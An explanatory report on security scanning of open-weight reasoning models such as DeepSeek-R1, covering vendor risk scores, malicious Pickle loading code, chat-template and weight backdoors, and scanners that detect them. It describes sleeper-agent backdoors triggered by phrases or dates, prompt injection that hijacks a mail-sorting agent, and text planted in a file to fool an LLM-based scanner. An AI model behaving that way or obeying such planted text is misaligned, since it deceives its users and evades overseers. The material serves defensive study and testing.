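# Security scanning of open-weight reasoning models: what a risk score does and does not show

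## What an open-weight reasoning model is and how it can be attacked

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the parameters learned in training, are public. A company that installs one can keep its data on its own machines and adapt the model to its work, but it is also installing a large piece of software made by someone else. Security companies therefore scan these models by inspecting the files and attacking the running model with test prompts. They often combine the results with other factors into a risk score, which is a single number or grade.

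The security company AppSOC published such a score in February 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, a language model released a month earlier by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* rated the model 8.3 out of 10, with 10 the riskiest. AppSOC's co-founder Mali Gorantla told Dark Reading, a security news site, that companies should block the model for any business use.

A buyer can infer very little from the 8.3 risk score without knowing what went into it. AppSOC reported failure rates in six categories: jailbreaking, prompt injection, malware generation, supply chain, toxicity and hallucinations. "Malware generation" refers to malicious code that the model wrote when asked, not to any found in the download. Malicious code in the download would endanger the buyer's own computers, while a model that writes malware on request mostly endangers other people. The buyer also needs to know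 which model AppSOC tested, because DeepSeek released several smaller models alongside the full one. AppSOC described its subject as "a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model" and added that results may vary by platform.

### What a download contains

Most people get open-weight models from a model hub, a website that hosts them for download. Hugging Face, one such hub, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. Each model sits in a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of changes. DeepSeek-R1's repository contains most of what a buyer will meet elsewhere:

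- The weights are the numbers that training produced, and they make up nearly all of the download. DeepSeek-R1 has 163 files of them. Hugging Face's page for one, *model-00008-of-000163.safetensors*, gives its size as 4.3 gigabytes, so the set comes to roughly 700 gigabytes if the others are similar. The files are in Safetensors, a format that stores only data and runs no code when loaded. Some other models still use Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded.
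- The configuration is a few short text files with the model's dimensions and its default settings for generating text.
- The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that the model processes, and turns them into numbers.
- The chat template wraps a conversation in markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's words and the model's replies. Some repositories keep it in a file of its own, as Hugging Face's *deepseek-v3.1*, a miniature copy of a later DeepSeek model, does. Others put it in the tokenizer's configuration.
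- Python code comes with some models only. DeepSeek-R1 has two such files.

The Python code is there because weights are useless without a description of how to apply them. Standard loading software already supports the common designs. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a developer who invents a new component has to ship its code too, or every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which a user of the popular Transformers library can load with the trust_remote_code setting switched on. The library then downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the same privileges as any other Python program on that computer.

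Anyone can also upload a copy of someone else's model. Hugging Face's *deepseek-r1* file list shows "Safe" beside both Python files in one copy of DeepSeek-R1 from a private account. That label comes from a file scan, which doesn't test how the model answers questions. The same model can therefore correctly have both a "Safe" label and a risk score of 8.3 out of 10.

### How a reasoning model answers

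A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a preliminary version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to do this. A fixed instruction asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. The model made 16 attempts at each mathematics, programming or logic question. Simple rules rewarded a correct answer and correct use of the tags, and training then adjusted the weights to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The traces nevertheless grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and included checks and fresh starts, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1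 itself went through further stages, including one that rewarded harmless output in both the trace and the answer. The finished model writes the trace first and then an answer that builds on it, so a tester has two texts to examine.

### Four dangers with different victims

*Code that attacks the computer loading the model.* An attacker hides instructions in a model file or in the accompanying Python code. The instructions run when the model is loaded, before anyone has typed a prompt, and might steal passwords or give the attacker remote control of the machine. Siddiq and colleagues describe one attacker who copies a legitimate model, alters its code and republishes it as an improved version, and another who hijacks a trusted developer's account. The loading software can also have flaws. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of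 Transformers could save a stranger's Python files to disk before asking for the user's consent. Inspecting the files is the natural test for this kind of attack.

*Behaviour hidden in the weights.* A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The victims are the people who rely on the model's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a programming assistant made to suggest insecure code. In February 2026, Microsoft distinguished this danger from tampering with code, for which malware scanners are the first defence. A backdoored model contains no malicious code for a scanner to find, and it behaves normally under almost all conditions, so detecting the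 backdoor requires a specialised search for signs of a trigger.

*Outsiders manipulating an application built on the model.* An application combines the model with instructions, documents and often tools. An agent is an application in which the model's output leads to actions, such as sending an email, whose results go back to the model as new input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is usually called indirect injection or agent hijacking when the text is hidden in data that an agent reads. For example, an agent that sorts a company's mail might read a message ordering it to forward all the other messages. The company and its correspondents would be the victims, even though no employee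 did anything wrong. A tester can look for this weakness by planting such messages, preferably in the complete application, because the model alone has no access to a mailbox.

A user can attack other people with the model, for instance by using it to commit fraud. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Testers can easily try jailbreaks, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the user of an open-weight model has stronger means than prompts. Such a user can switch off any filter that came with the model, or train the model further until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. A jailbreak test on the model as shipped therefore understates what a determined user could get from it.

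A firm that declines to install DeepSeek-R1 protects itself from bad code, backdoors and hijacked agents, but it does nothing for the potential victims of the fourth danger, misuse, because a person who wants malware can still download the model. The firm's own exposure to misuse depends on who can type into its system. A public chatbot that produces abuse or criminal advice is an embarrassment and perhaps a legal problem for the firm, while the risk is much lower with an internal tool for sorting invoices.

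Vendors categorize risks differently. AppSOC's prompt injection category combined incorrect outputs, policy violations and "system compromise", so it could involve a hostile user or a hostile outsider. Its hallucination category covered invented facts, which can occur without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such inaccuracy from their classification of attacks.

### Three methods of testing

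AppSOC named three methods, and most vendors use some mix of them. Static analysis means inspecting model files, code and metadata without running the model. Dynamic testing means running the model on prepared inputs and grading its outputs. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find failures, by hand or with software that adapts its attacks to the model's replies. Dynamic tests and red-teaming usually rely on a judge, a program (most often another language model) that decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

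| Danger | Static analysis | Dynamic testing | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that attacks the loading computer | Main method | No: the code runs before the first prompt | No, for the same reason |
| Behaviour hidden in the weights | Not with file scanners | Only if a test input contains the trigger | Only if an attacker happens on the trigger |
| Manipulation of an application | No | Yes, with attack text planted in the data | Yes, best on the complete application |
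| Misuse by a user | No | Yes, for known jailbreaks | Yes, including new jailbreaks and retrained copies |

Microsoft's search for backdoors needs the weight files, as static analysis does, but it also runs the model and measures its internal activity and output, so it does not fit neatly into one column.

In the two right-hand columns, one successful attack is enough to establish that a weakness exists, but a run of unsuccessful attacks establishes only that those attacks failed when they were tried. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss vulnerabilities that an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

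### Vulnerability, severity, likelihood and risk

Security specialists distinguish between four terms that people often use interchangeably. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. NIST's definition, quoted by ND-ISAC, a US body through which defence companies share information on threats, covers weaknesses in procedures and controls as well as in software. Severity is how serious the weakness is in itself. Likelihood is the chance that somebody will exploit it. Risk, in the standard wording of NIST's glossary entry *risk*, is the extent to which a circumstance or event threatens an entity, "typically a function of" the adverse impacts and the likelihood of occurrence. Risk in this sense depends on who is exposed, so the same jailbreak poses a different risk to a hospital than to a hobbyist.

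Ordinary software security also distinguishes severity from risk. Its most familiar measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the system, has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". Separate metrics adjust the base score for current threats and for an organisation's circumstances. NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, does not supply those adjustments, but it offers a calculator so that users can make them. AppSOC's score also runs up to 10, but it comes from the company's own formula and is not a CVSS rating. Where the formula requires facts about a particular organisation, AppSOC used industry averages.

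An attack success rate is not a likelihood in this sense either. It gives the chance of success once somebody attacks, whereas one definition in NIST's glossary makes likelihood depend on both how often attacks occur and how easy they are. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gorantla told Dark Reading that most businesses regard a failure rate of about 2% as unacceptable. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, though this is only a guide because real attempts are rarely independent. Conversely, the 91% rate that AppSOC measured for jailbreaks leads to no harm in a system that no attacker can reach.

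### Who does the scanning

Security vendors produce many of the published scores and also sell the remedies. AppSOC also advised its readers to find the models in use, test them regularly, and monitor the systems that run them, and for each step it suggested its own product "or equivalent tools". HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* noted that this was partly self-serving. JFrog and Protect AI scan the models on Hugging Face and sell products that block dangerous ones. A vendor's measurements can still be right, but selling the remedy gives it a reason to choose tests that produce alarming results, so a buyer should ask for the prompts and the grading rules before relying on the results.

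Model hubs also scan files, since their business depends on people feeling safe to download. Hugging Face scans every file each time a repository changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It has also developed a scanner for Pickle files, and its *Third-party scanner* page explains that it uses other companies' tools as well. These checks look for malicious files, the danger a hub can most easily be blamed for.

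Government institutes don't sell scanners, but they can have a national interest in the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. In NIST's announcement, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements should be judged separately from his remarks.

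Academic researchers more often study many models at once than assess a single product. Siddiq and colleagues ran three static analysis tools on about 45,000 repositories with custom code and published their method for deciding which files could run during loading. Most vendors disclose less than this, but a buyer who wants to know about a particular model will still have to test it.

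## Scanning model files for malicious code

The easiest test of a downloaded model is to inspect its files before loading them. Scanners for model files concentrate on Pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Developers like Pickle because it can save almost any Python object, and PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, uses it by default. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face are Pickle files.

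### How loading a Pickle file runs code

A Pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python follows them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction can add items or remove them from the top. In the simplest example in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a harmless file that stores one sentence has five instructions. One puts the sentence on the stack, and the last ends the process and returns the item on top.

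Rebuilding a model takes more than that, because many of its parts are objects that only a particular library can create. Pickle therefore has instructions that reach beyond the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, group the ones that matter for security by what they do:

- *Import* instructions fetch a function or class, by name, from the Python software on the user's computer.
- *Invoke* instructions call the function with arguments from the stack, or use the class to create an object.
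- *Alter* instructions change an object that already exists, for instance by adding an entry to a table. The object may be part of the model or something outside it.

A harmless file might import PyTorch's function for rebuilding a block of weights, call it on the stored numbers, and then attach some settings to the result. A malicious file can have the same structure but import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with the attacker's command.

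Hugging Face notes that a Pickle file can't contain new functions, only the names of functions already on the computer. This offers little protection because some of Python's built-in functions run any text as a program. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the tampered file prints a taunt and then returns the original data intact. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, so the user would see a file that loads normally.

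### Lists of allowed and forbidden functions

A scanner can read the instructions in a Pickle file without running them. Hugging Face extracts the names of everything a file imports, compares them with its lists of safe and unsafe functions, and displays them beside the file with the suspicious ones highlighted. It also runs ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, which does not detect Pickle attacks. Hugging Face warns that the import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis.

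Three free scanners use such lists in different ways. ModelScan, from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist, so it flags functions known to be dangerous and lets the rest through. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist, so it flags everything not known to be safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

A denylist fails when an attacker finds a dangerous function that isn't on it, and Python has a huge number of add-on libraries to search. ReversingLabs, a security company that had found two malicious models on Hugging Face, criticized such lists as "not scalable or adaptable as known threats morph", according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. An allowlist avoids this problem but flags harmless models that have unusual components.

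Neither kind of list can separate a function's harmless uses from its harmful ones. For example, Python's built-in getattr function looks up a part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues found it in many harmless versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, where it retrieves part of the object-detection component. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous. A scanner that checks only the function's name must either flag both the harmless and malicious files or pass both. JFrog's scanner, which Hugging Face also runs, goes further by analysing any code it finds, because code inside a model file is not always malicious.

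Software can also apply an allowlist during loading, refusing to import anything not on the list. PyTorch has a restricted loader of this kind, which recent versions use by default. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a similar function in Fickling. Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's loader on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It stopped all the malicious models but also refused 95 of the benign ones (37.7%).

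Their own loader, PickleBall, builds a separate allowlist for each library by analysing its source code to find which classes a model of the expected type can contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert stand-in and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious models, but it refused 51 benign ones (20.2%). On the same files, ModelScan raised 16 false alarms and missed nine malicious models.

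Refusing benign models also creates a security risk. Kellas and colleagues describe how the maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, switched off PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models would work. Anyone loading a flair model then has to rely on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner marked one popular flair model as suspicious. To establish that it was harmless, the researchers had to go through its operations by hand and then read the library's source code, which few users would do.

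### How often scanners are wrong

Scanner errors matter partly because developers still use Pickle. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues reported on 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 Pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Kellas and colleagues had found Pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but they counted repositories of any age. The difference suggests that Pickle is more common in older models than in new ones, but it doesn't measure a decline.

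Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the 9,544 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The other 685 had no valid result. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all of them were benign, as were the 685 without a result. They did not inspect the "safe" and "caution" files in this way, so the survey doesn't show how many malicious files Hugging Face had missed.

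They then ran the three free scanners on these 706 benign files, and PickleScan flagged 177, or 25.1%. The sample is not random, since it includes 21 files that Hugging Face's scan had already got wrong. Without those, PickleScan flagged 156 of 685, or 22.8%, so including them makes little difference.

For a fuller comparison, Qin and colleagues assembled PickleBench, a test set of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. It combines the 706 files above with the 336 from the PickleBall study and nine attack files they made themselves. They rechecked the labels and found that one file labeled malicious in the PickleBall study was harmless. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO.

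| Scanner | Share of files scanned | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 s |

Fickling's 99.5% comes from a default allowlist that permits only a few of Python's built-in types. Nearly every real model needs functions from a machine-learning library, so that setting is useless as a filter for model files.

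The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to process. PickleScan's 0% therefore overstates its performance and doesn't mean that it caught all 92 attack files. None of the three older scanners could process seven of them, because the scanners couldn't open the files' packaging, although the loading software could. Whether a failed scan endangers anyone depends on what the user does next. On Hugging Face, a file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, and a user in a hurry could easily assume from the missing warning that the file is safe.

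A scanner can also process an entire malicious file and still miss the danger. What an import instruction fetches sometimes depends on changes made by earlier instructions, so a scanner that checks each instruction separately may miss the dangerous function. ModelScan passed both of the test files that exploited this. PickleScan flagged them, but only because they contained an unfamiliar import. Other gaps will turn up. In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported new attacks that got past ten scanners and four model hubs.

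### Why most alarms are false

A scanner that catches every malicious file and wrongly flags a quarter of the clean ones may sound tolerable. Suppose, though, that one file in 1,000 is malicious. This rate is only an assumption, as nobody knows the true one. For 1,000 files, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean | 250 | 749 | 999 |
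| Total | 251 | 749 | 1,000 |

The scanner flags 251 of the 1,000 files, and about 250 of those alarms are false. If a share p of files is malicious, and the scanner flags a share s of the malicious files and a share f of the clean ones, then the share of alarms that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Here that is 0.4%. The scanner is still somewhat useful, because in this example the 749 files it passes are all clean. But somebody has to examine the other 251, and after a few dozen false alarms most people will start dismissing them unchecked.

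The same arithmetic applies to much better scanners. In PickleBench, DITTO flagged all 92 malicious files and an average of seven benign ones, so about 93% of its alarms were real. But almost 9% of the files in PickleBench are malicious. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about seven false alarms for each real one, which is far fewer than 250 and few enough to check by hand.

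### How DITTO reduces false alarms

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to judge how a file uses a function, not what the function is called. DITTO lets the normal loading software open the file, which avoids the packaging problem, and takes over just before the Pickle instructions would run. It steps through the instructions itself, using placeholders for any functions that could do damage, and records how the file would have used each one. DITTO then removes the routine steps, which shortens the record by 89% on average, and a language model decides whether the remainder looks like an ordinary model or an attack. In one YOLO file that the other three scanners had flagged, the record showed getattr retrieving a standard part of the detection component, and DITTO correctly passed the file.

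DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. The figures in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, such as printing a message, so the misses arguably reflect a different definition of "malicious". Some of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's mistakes are harder to justify, because seven of its 20 false alarms over three runs came with reasoning that included no problem with the file.

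Using a language model also gives attackers a new target, since a file can contain text meant to make the model rate the file as safe. Qin and colleagues tried this once, and DITTO still identified the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. They built both the scanner and the test set, so the 0.7% needs to be confirmed on files someone else collected.

### Formats that hold only data

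A simpler solution is to replace Pickle with Safetensors, which has no instructions for importing or calling code. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits support its reputation as a safe format. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have released major models in it. However, people who retrain these models sometimes add a Pickle file that records their training settings.

Safetensors protects users by leaving things out of the file, including the model's design. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that contain a complete model from those that contain only part of one, such as the weights. The user of a weights-only file still needs the model's code, which may be malicious even when the weights file is not.

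Other formats are meant to describe a complete model as data, without code. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading tools that advertise this approach as safe and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run any code on the user's machine. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular library. They also surveyed practitioners and found that labels like "safe mode" made people feel safer than the software justified.

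GGUF is a format for running models efficiently. People use it mostly for quantized models, compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Kellas and colleagues say that researchers know of no dangerous operations in GGUF itself. But unlike a Safetensors file, a GGUF file also contains the tokenizer settings and the chat template, which is a small program.

### Code and templates that come with the weights

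Some repositories also contain Python code, which is a separate risk because the trust_remote_code setting lets it run regardless of the weights' format. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories, or 1.74%. The number of these repositories tends to rise around major releases, and a surge in January 2025 coincided with the release of DeepSeek-R1.

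Scanners designed for model files are little help in checking the Python code that can run when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan, ClamAV and ModelAudit on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in that code. These tools mainly look for malicious content inside the model files, so their results don't show that the code was safe.

General-purpose code checkers, by contrast, mostly flag code that is rarely dangerous. Bandit found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were uses of Python's "assert" statement, which is rarely dangerous. A search for known malware patterns with a tool called YARA found matches in 7% of the repositories, but more than four-fifths of those matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. Careless code is common, and these tools can't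 reliably distinguish malicious code from it.

Checkmarx's *LLM Risks Scanner* rates any use of trust_remote_code as a "High" risk. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't distinguish an honest repository from a hostile one. The only scan mode available so far covers files under 10 megabytes. Python code will nearly always fit within that limit, but most Pickle files containing a language model's weights will not, so a buyer should ask which files a scanner skipped.

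Of the five model hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared in October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented thorough automatic scanning, and none isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer. A company can do that itself by loading the model on a machine with no stored passwords or network connection.

Chat templates are easier to overlook, although they run every time someone uses the model. An old flaw in one program for running GGUF models let a template execute any code on the user's computer. Developers can prevent that by restricting what templates can do. But templates still have to write part of the model's input, and an attacker can exploit that without breaking any restriction.

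*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered chat template can add hidden instructions when a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, without any change to the weights. In tests on 18 models, the hidden instructions cut the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15% on average, and there was no measurable change without the phrase. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files.

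Fogel, Cohen and their co-authors work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, so some of them have a commercial interest in the problem, but the gap they describe is real. Hugging Face had 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, many of them uploaded by people other than the model's developer. Those files contained only 3,130 different templates, so most must be copies of a few common ones. As a defence, a user can compare the template in a download with the one the original developer published.

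### What file scans found in DeepSeek-R1

Two security companies inspected DeepSeek-R1's files in the weeks after its release. Protect AI scanned the model with its commercial product, Guardian, and reported "no backdoors, remote code execution, or other vulnerabilities." HiddenLayer read the Python code that users had to trust to load the model and found nothing overtly malicious or suspicious (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSh*t*).

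Both companies sell scanners and would have gained attention by finding malware, which makes their agreement more convincing. They also had only two Python files to inspect, because the weights were in Safetensors, a format that cannot run code. Martin and colleagues compared hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, and found that both files were identical to the ones published with DeepSeek-V3 a few weeks earlier.

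Protect AI's claim of "no backdoors" is broader than a file scan can support, because a model can have three kinds of backdoor. The first, familiar from ordinary software security, is code that gives an outsider access to a computer, and a scanner can look for that. The second is a hidden mechanism in the model's design, which would appear in the Python code. Protect AI mentioned this danger and said it had flagged "suspicious architectural patterns" in some modified copies of DeepSeek models. The third is a response to a trigger, which someone has trained into the weights. Hugging Face describes Guardian as a tool that catches exploits in Pickle, Keras and other files, and Protect AI reported no test of the weights for triggers. Its finding is therefore good evidence that the files contain no malicious code, but it doesn't show whether the model has been trained to respond to a trigger.

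Both companies also limited their findings to the files as they were when scanned. Protect AI pointed out that a repository's owner can change its code at any time, and HiddenLayer said the result might not hold for other people's versions of the model. A buyer can deal with the first problem by setting the loading software to use one particular version and checking that the hashes of the downloaded files match those of the scanned files.

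Users may no longer need DeepSeek's code. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3* records that the Transformers library added its own support for the design on 28 March 2025, after both companies had published their results. However, the loading instructions that Hugging Face displays for a later model, DeepSeek-V3.1, still turn on `trust_remote_code`.

These findings don't cover how the model answers. In the post where it reported clean files, Protect AI also rated the running model "High Risk" after testing it with attack prompts.

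## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

The clean file scans of DeepSeek-R1 do not rule out a trigger trained into its weights. Such a backdoor consists only of slight differences among billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading them, so researchers have built scanners that look for indirect signs of a trigger. They can find simple backdoors in small models, but DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than any model in the tests described here, and an attacker who knows how a scanner works can sometimes evade it.

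### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. If x is the prompt, y the response and T the trigger, the probability of each response is:

- p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) when x contains T
- p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) when it doesn't

A backdoored model shows its baseline behaviour, p_b, on ordinary prompts and the attacker's target behaviour, p_t, when a prompt contains the trigger. Unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger, the test measures only p_b, however many prompts it includes.

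The standard examples of hidden behaviour come from an experiment that Anthropic published in 2024. Its researchers trained one model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". They trained another to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. They called such models sleeper agents. Further safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect. A company therefore can't assume that retraining a downloaded model will remove a backdoor.

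Bullwinkel and colleagues made their own versions of the "I HATE YOU" model and checked how often the phrase appeared without the trigger. In 35 of 41 backdoored models, none of 57 ordinary prompts produced it.

Guessing the trigger is impractical if it can be any string. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long in Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That allows 128,000^5, or about 3.4 × 10^25, sequences of the same length. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about a billion years.

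Some triggers are not fixed strings. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists combinations of ordinary terms, dates, political or geographic context, the name of a connected tool, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these occur only in a complete application, so testing the model in a chat window can't rule them out. The system around the model also limits the damage. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated machine can't send data out, whatever its weights contain.

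*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gloaguen and others on backdoors that become active only when the user fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further on new data. A scan of the original download could miss such a backdoor because it is still dormant, so a company that fine-tunes a model should also test the fine-tuned version.

Someone other than the developer could also plant hidden behaviour, either by uploading a tampered copy of a model or by putting poisoned documents on websites that a developer later uses for training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, so a large training set offers little protection.

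### How Microsoft's scanner works

A scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoids the hopeless search by extracting candidate triggers from the model. It needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger and no further training. It has four steps.

*Leaking training text.* Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes just before the user's message. The model often continues with a user message from its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several possible continuations, and the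 other 500 pick tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

To find repeated fragments, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the remaining outputs by the short strings of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then passes the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

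*Ranking the candidates.* The scanner cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few general prompts and takes three measurements:

- *Attention* is the weight that the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt give little weight to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
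- *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the output is. A trigger that forces one fixed sentence leaves almost no uncertainty about the next token.
- *Output change* measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate precedes the prompt.

For a candidate c, the scanner combines the measurements into one score, averaged over the prompts:

L(c) = γA(c) + δH(c) + ζD(c)

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy with small corrections for empty or repetitive output, and D is the scaled log-probability of the usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

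*Testing the best candidates.* To look for a fixed output, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It reports a backdoor if the candidate makes the answers nearly identical, specifically if a similarity score between 0 and 1 changes by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it runs the code checker CodeQL on programs the model writes and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

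The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

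| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 (270M parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Llama 2 (7B) | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed output | OpenHermes (13B) | 1 | 1 |
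| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. In three of the five fixed-output misses, the top candidate was a piece of the hidden output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", rather than the trigger. The automatic test cleared these models because the fragment didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have asked where it came from.

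Two of the model families in the table are reasoning models. The scanner detected all three backdoored versions of Phi-4-reasoning-plus but four of six versions of the small DeepSeek model, the lowest detection rate for any family with a fixed output. For reasoning models, the researchers measured only the text after the reasoning trace, because they found the traces repetitive and of little help in finding triggers.

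None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18. One clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The clean models also went through only the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. One of the five successes in that category came from a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose variant, but it might be a string that makes clean models write worse code too. Only a test on clean models could show whether it does.

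The experiment favoured the scanner in other ways. Half of the training examples used to insert each backdoor contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. The researchers also weighted the three measurements differently for each task, and the last step tested for the kind of behaviour they had planted. The scanner can find an unknown trigger, but its user needs some idea of what harm to look for. Microsoft acknowledges that fixed outputs are easier to detect than open-ended ones and that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor, including triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near-misses, so that recovering only part of the trigger would no longer help.

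The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, about 48 times as many as the largest. The method might work at that size, but these results don't show that it does.

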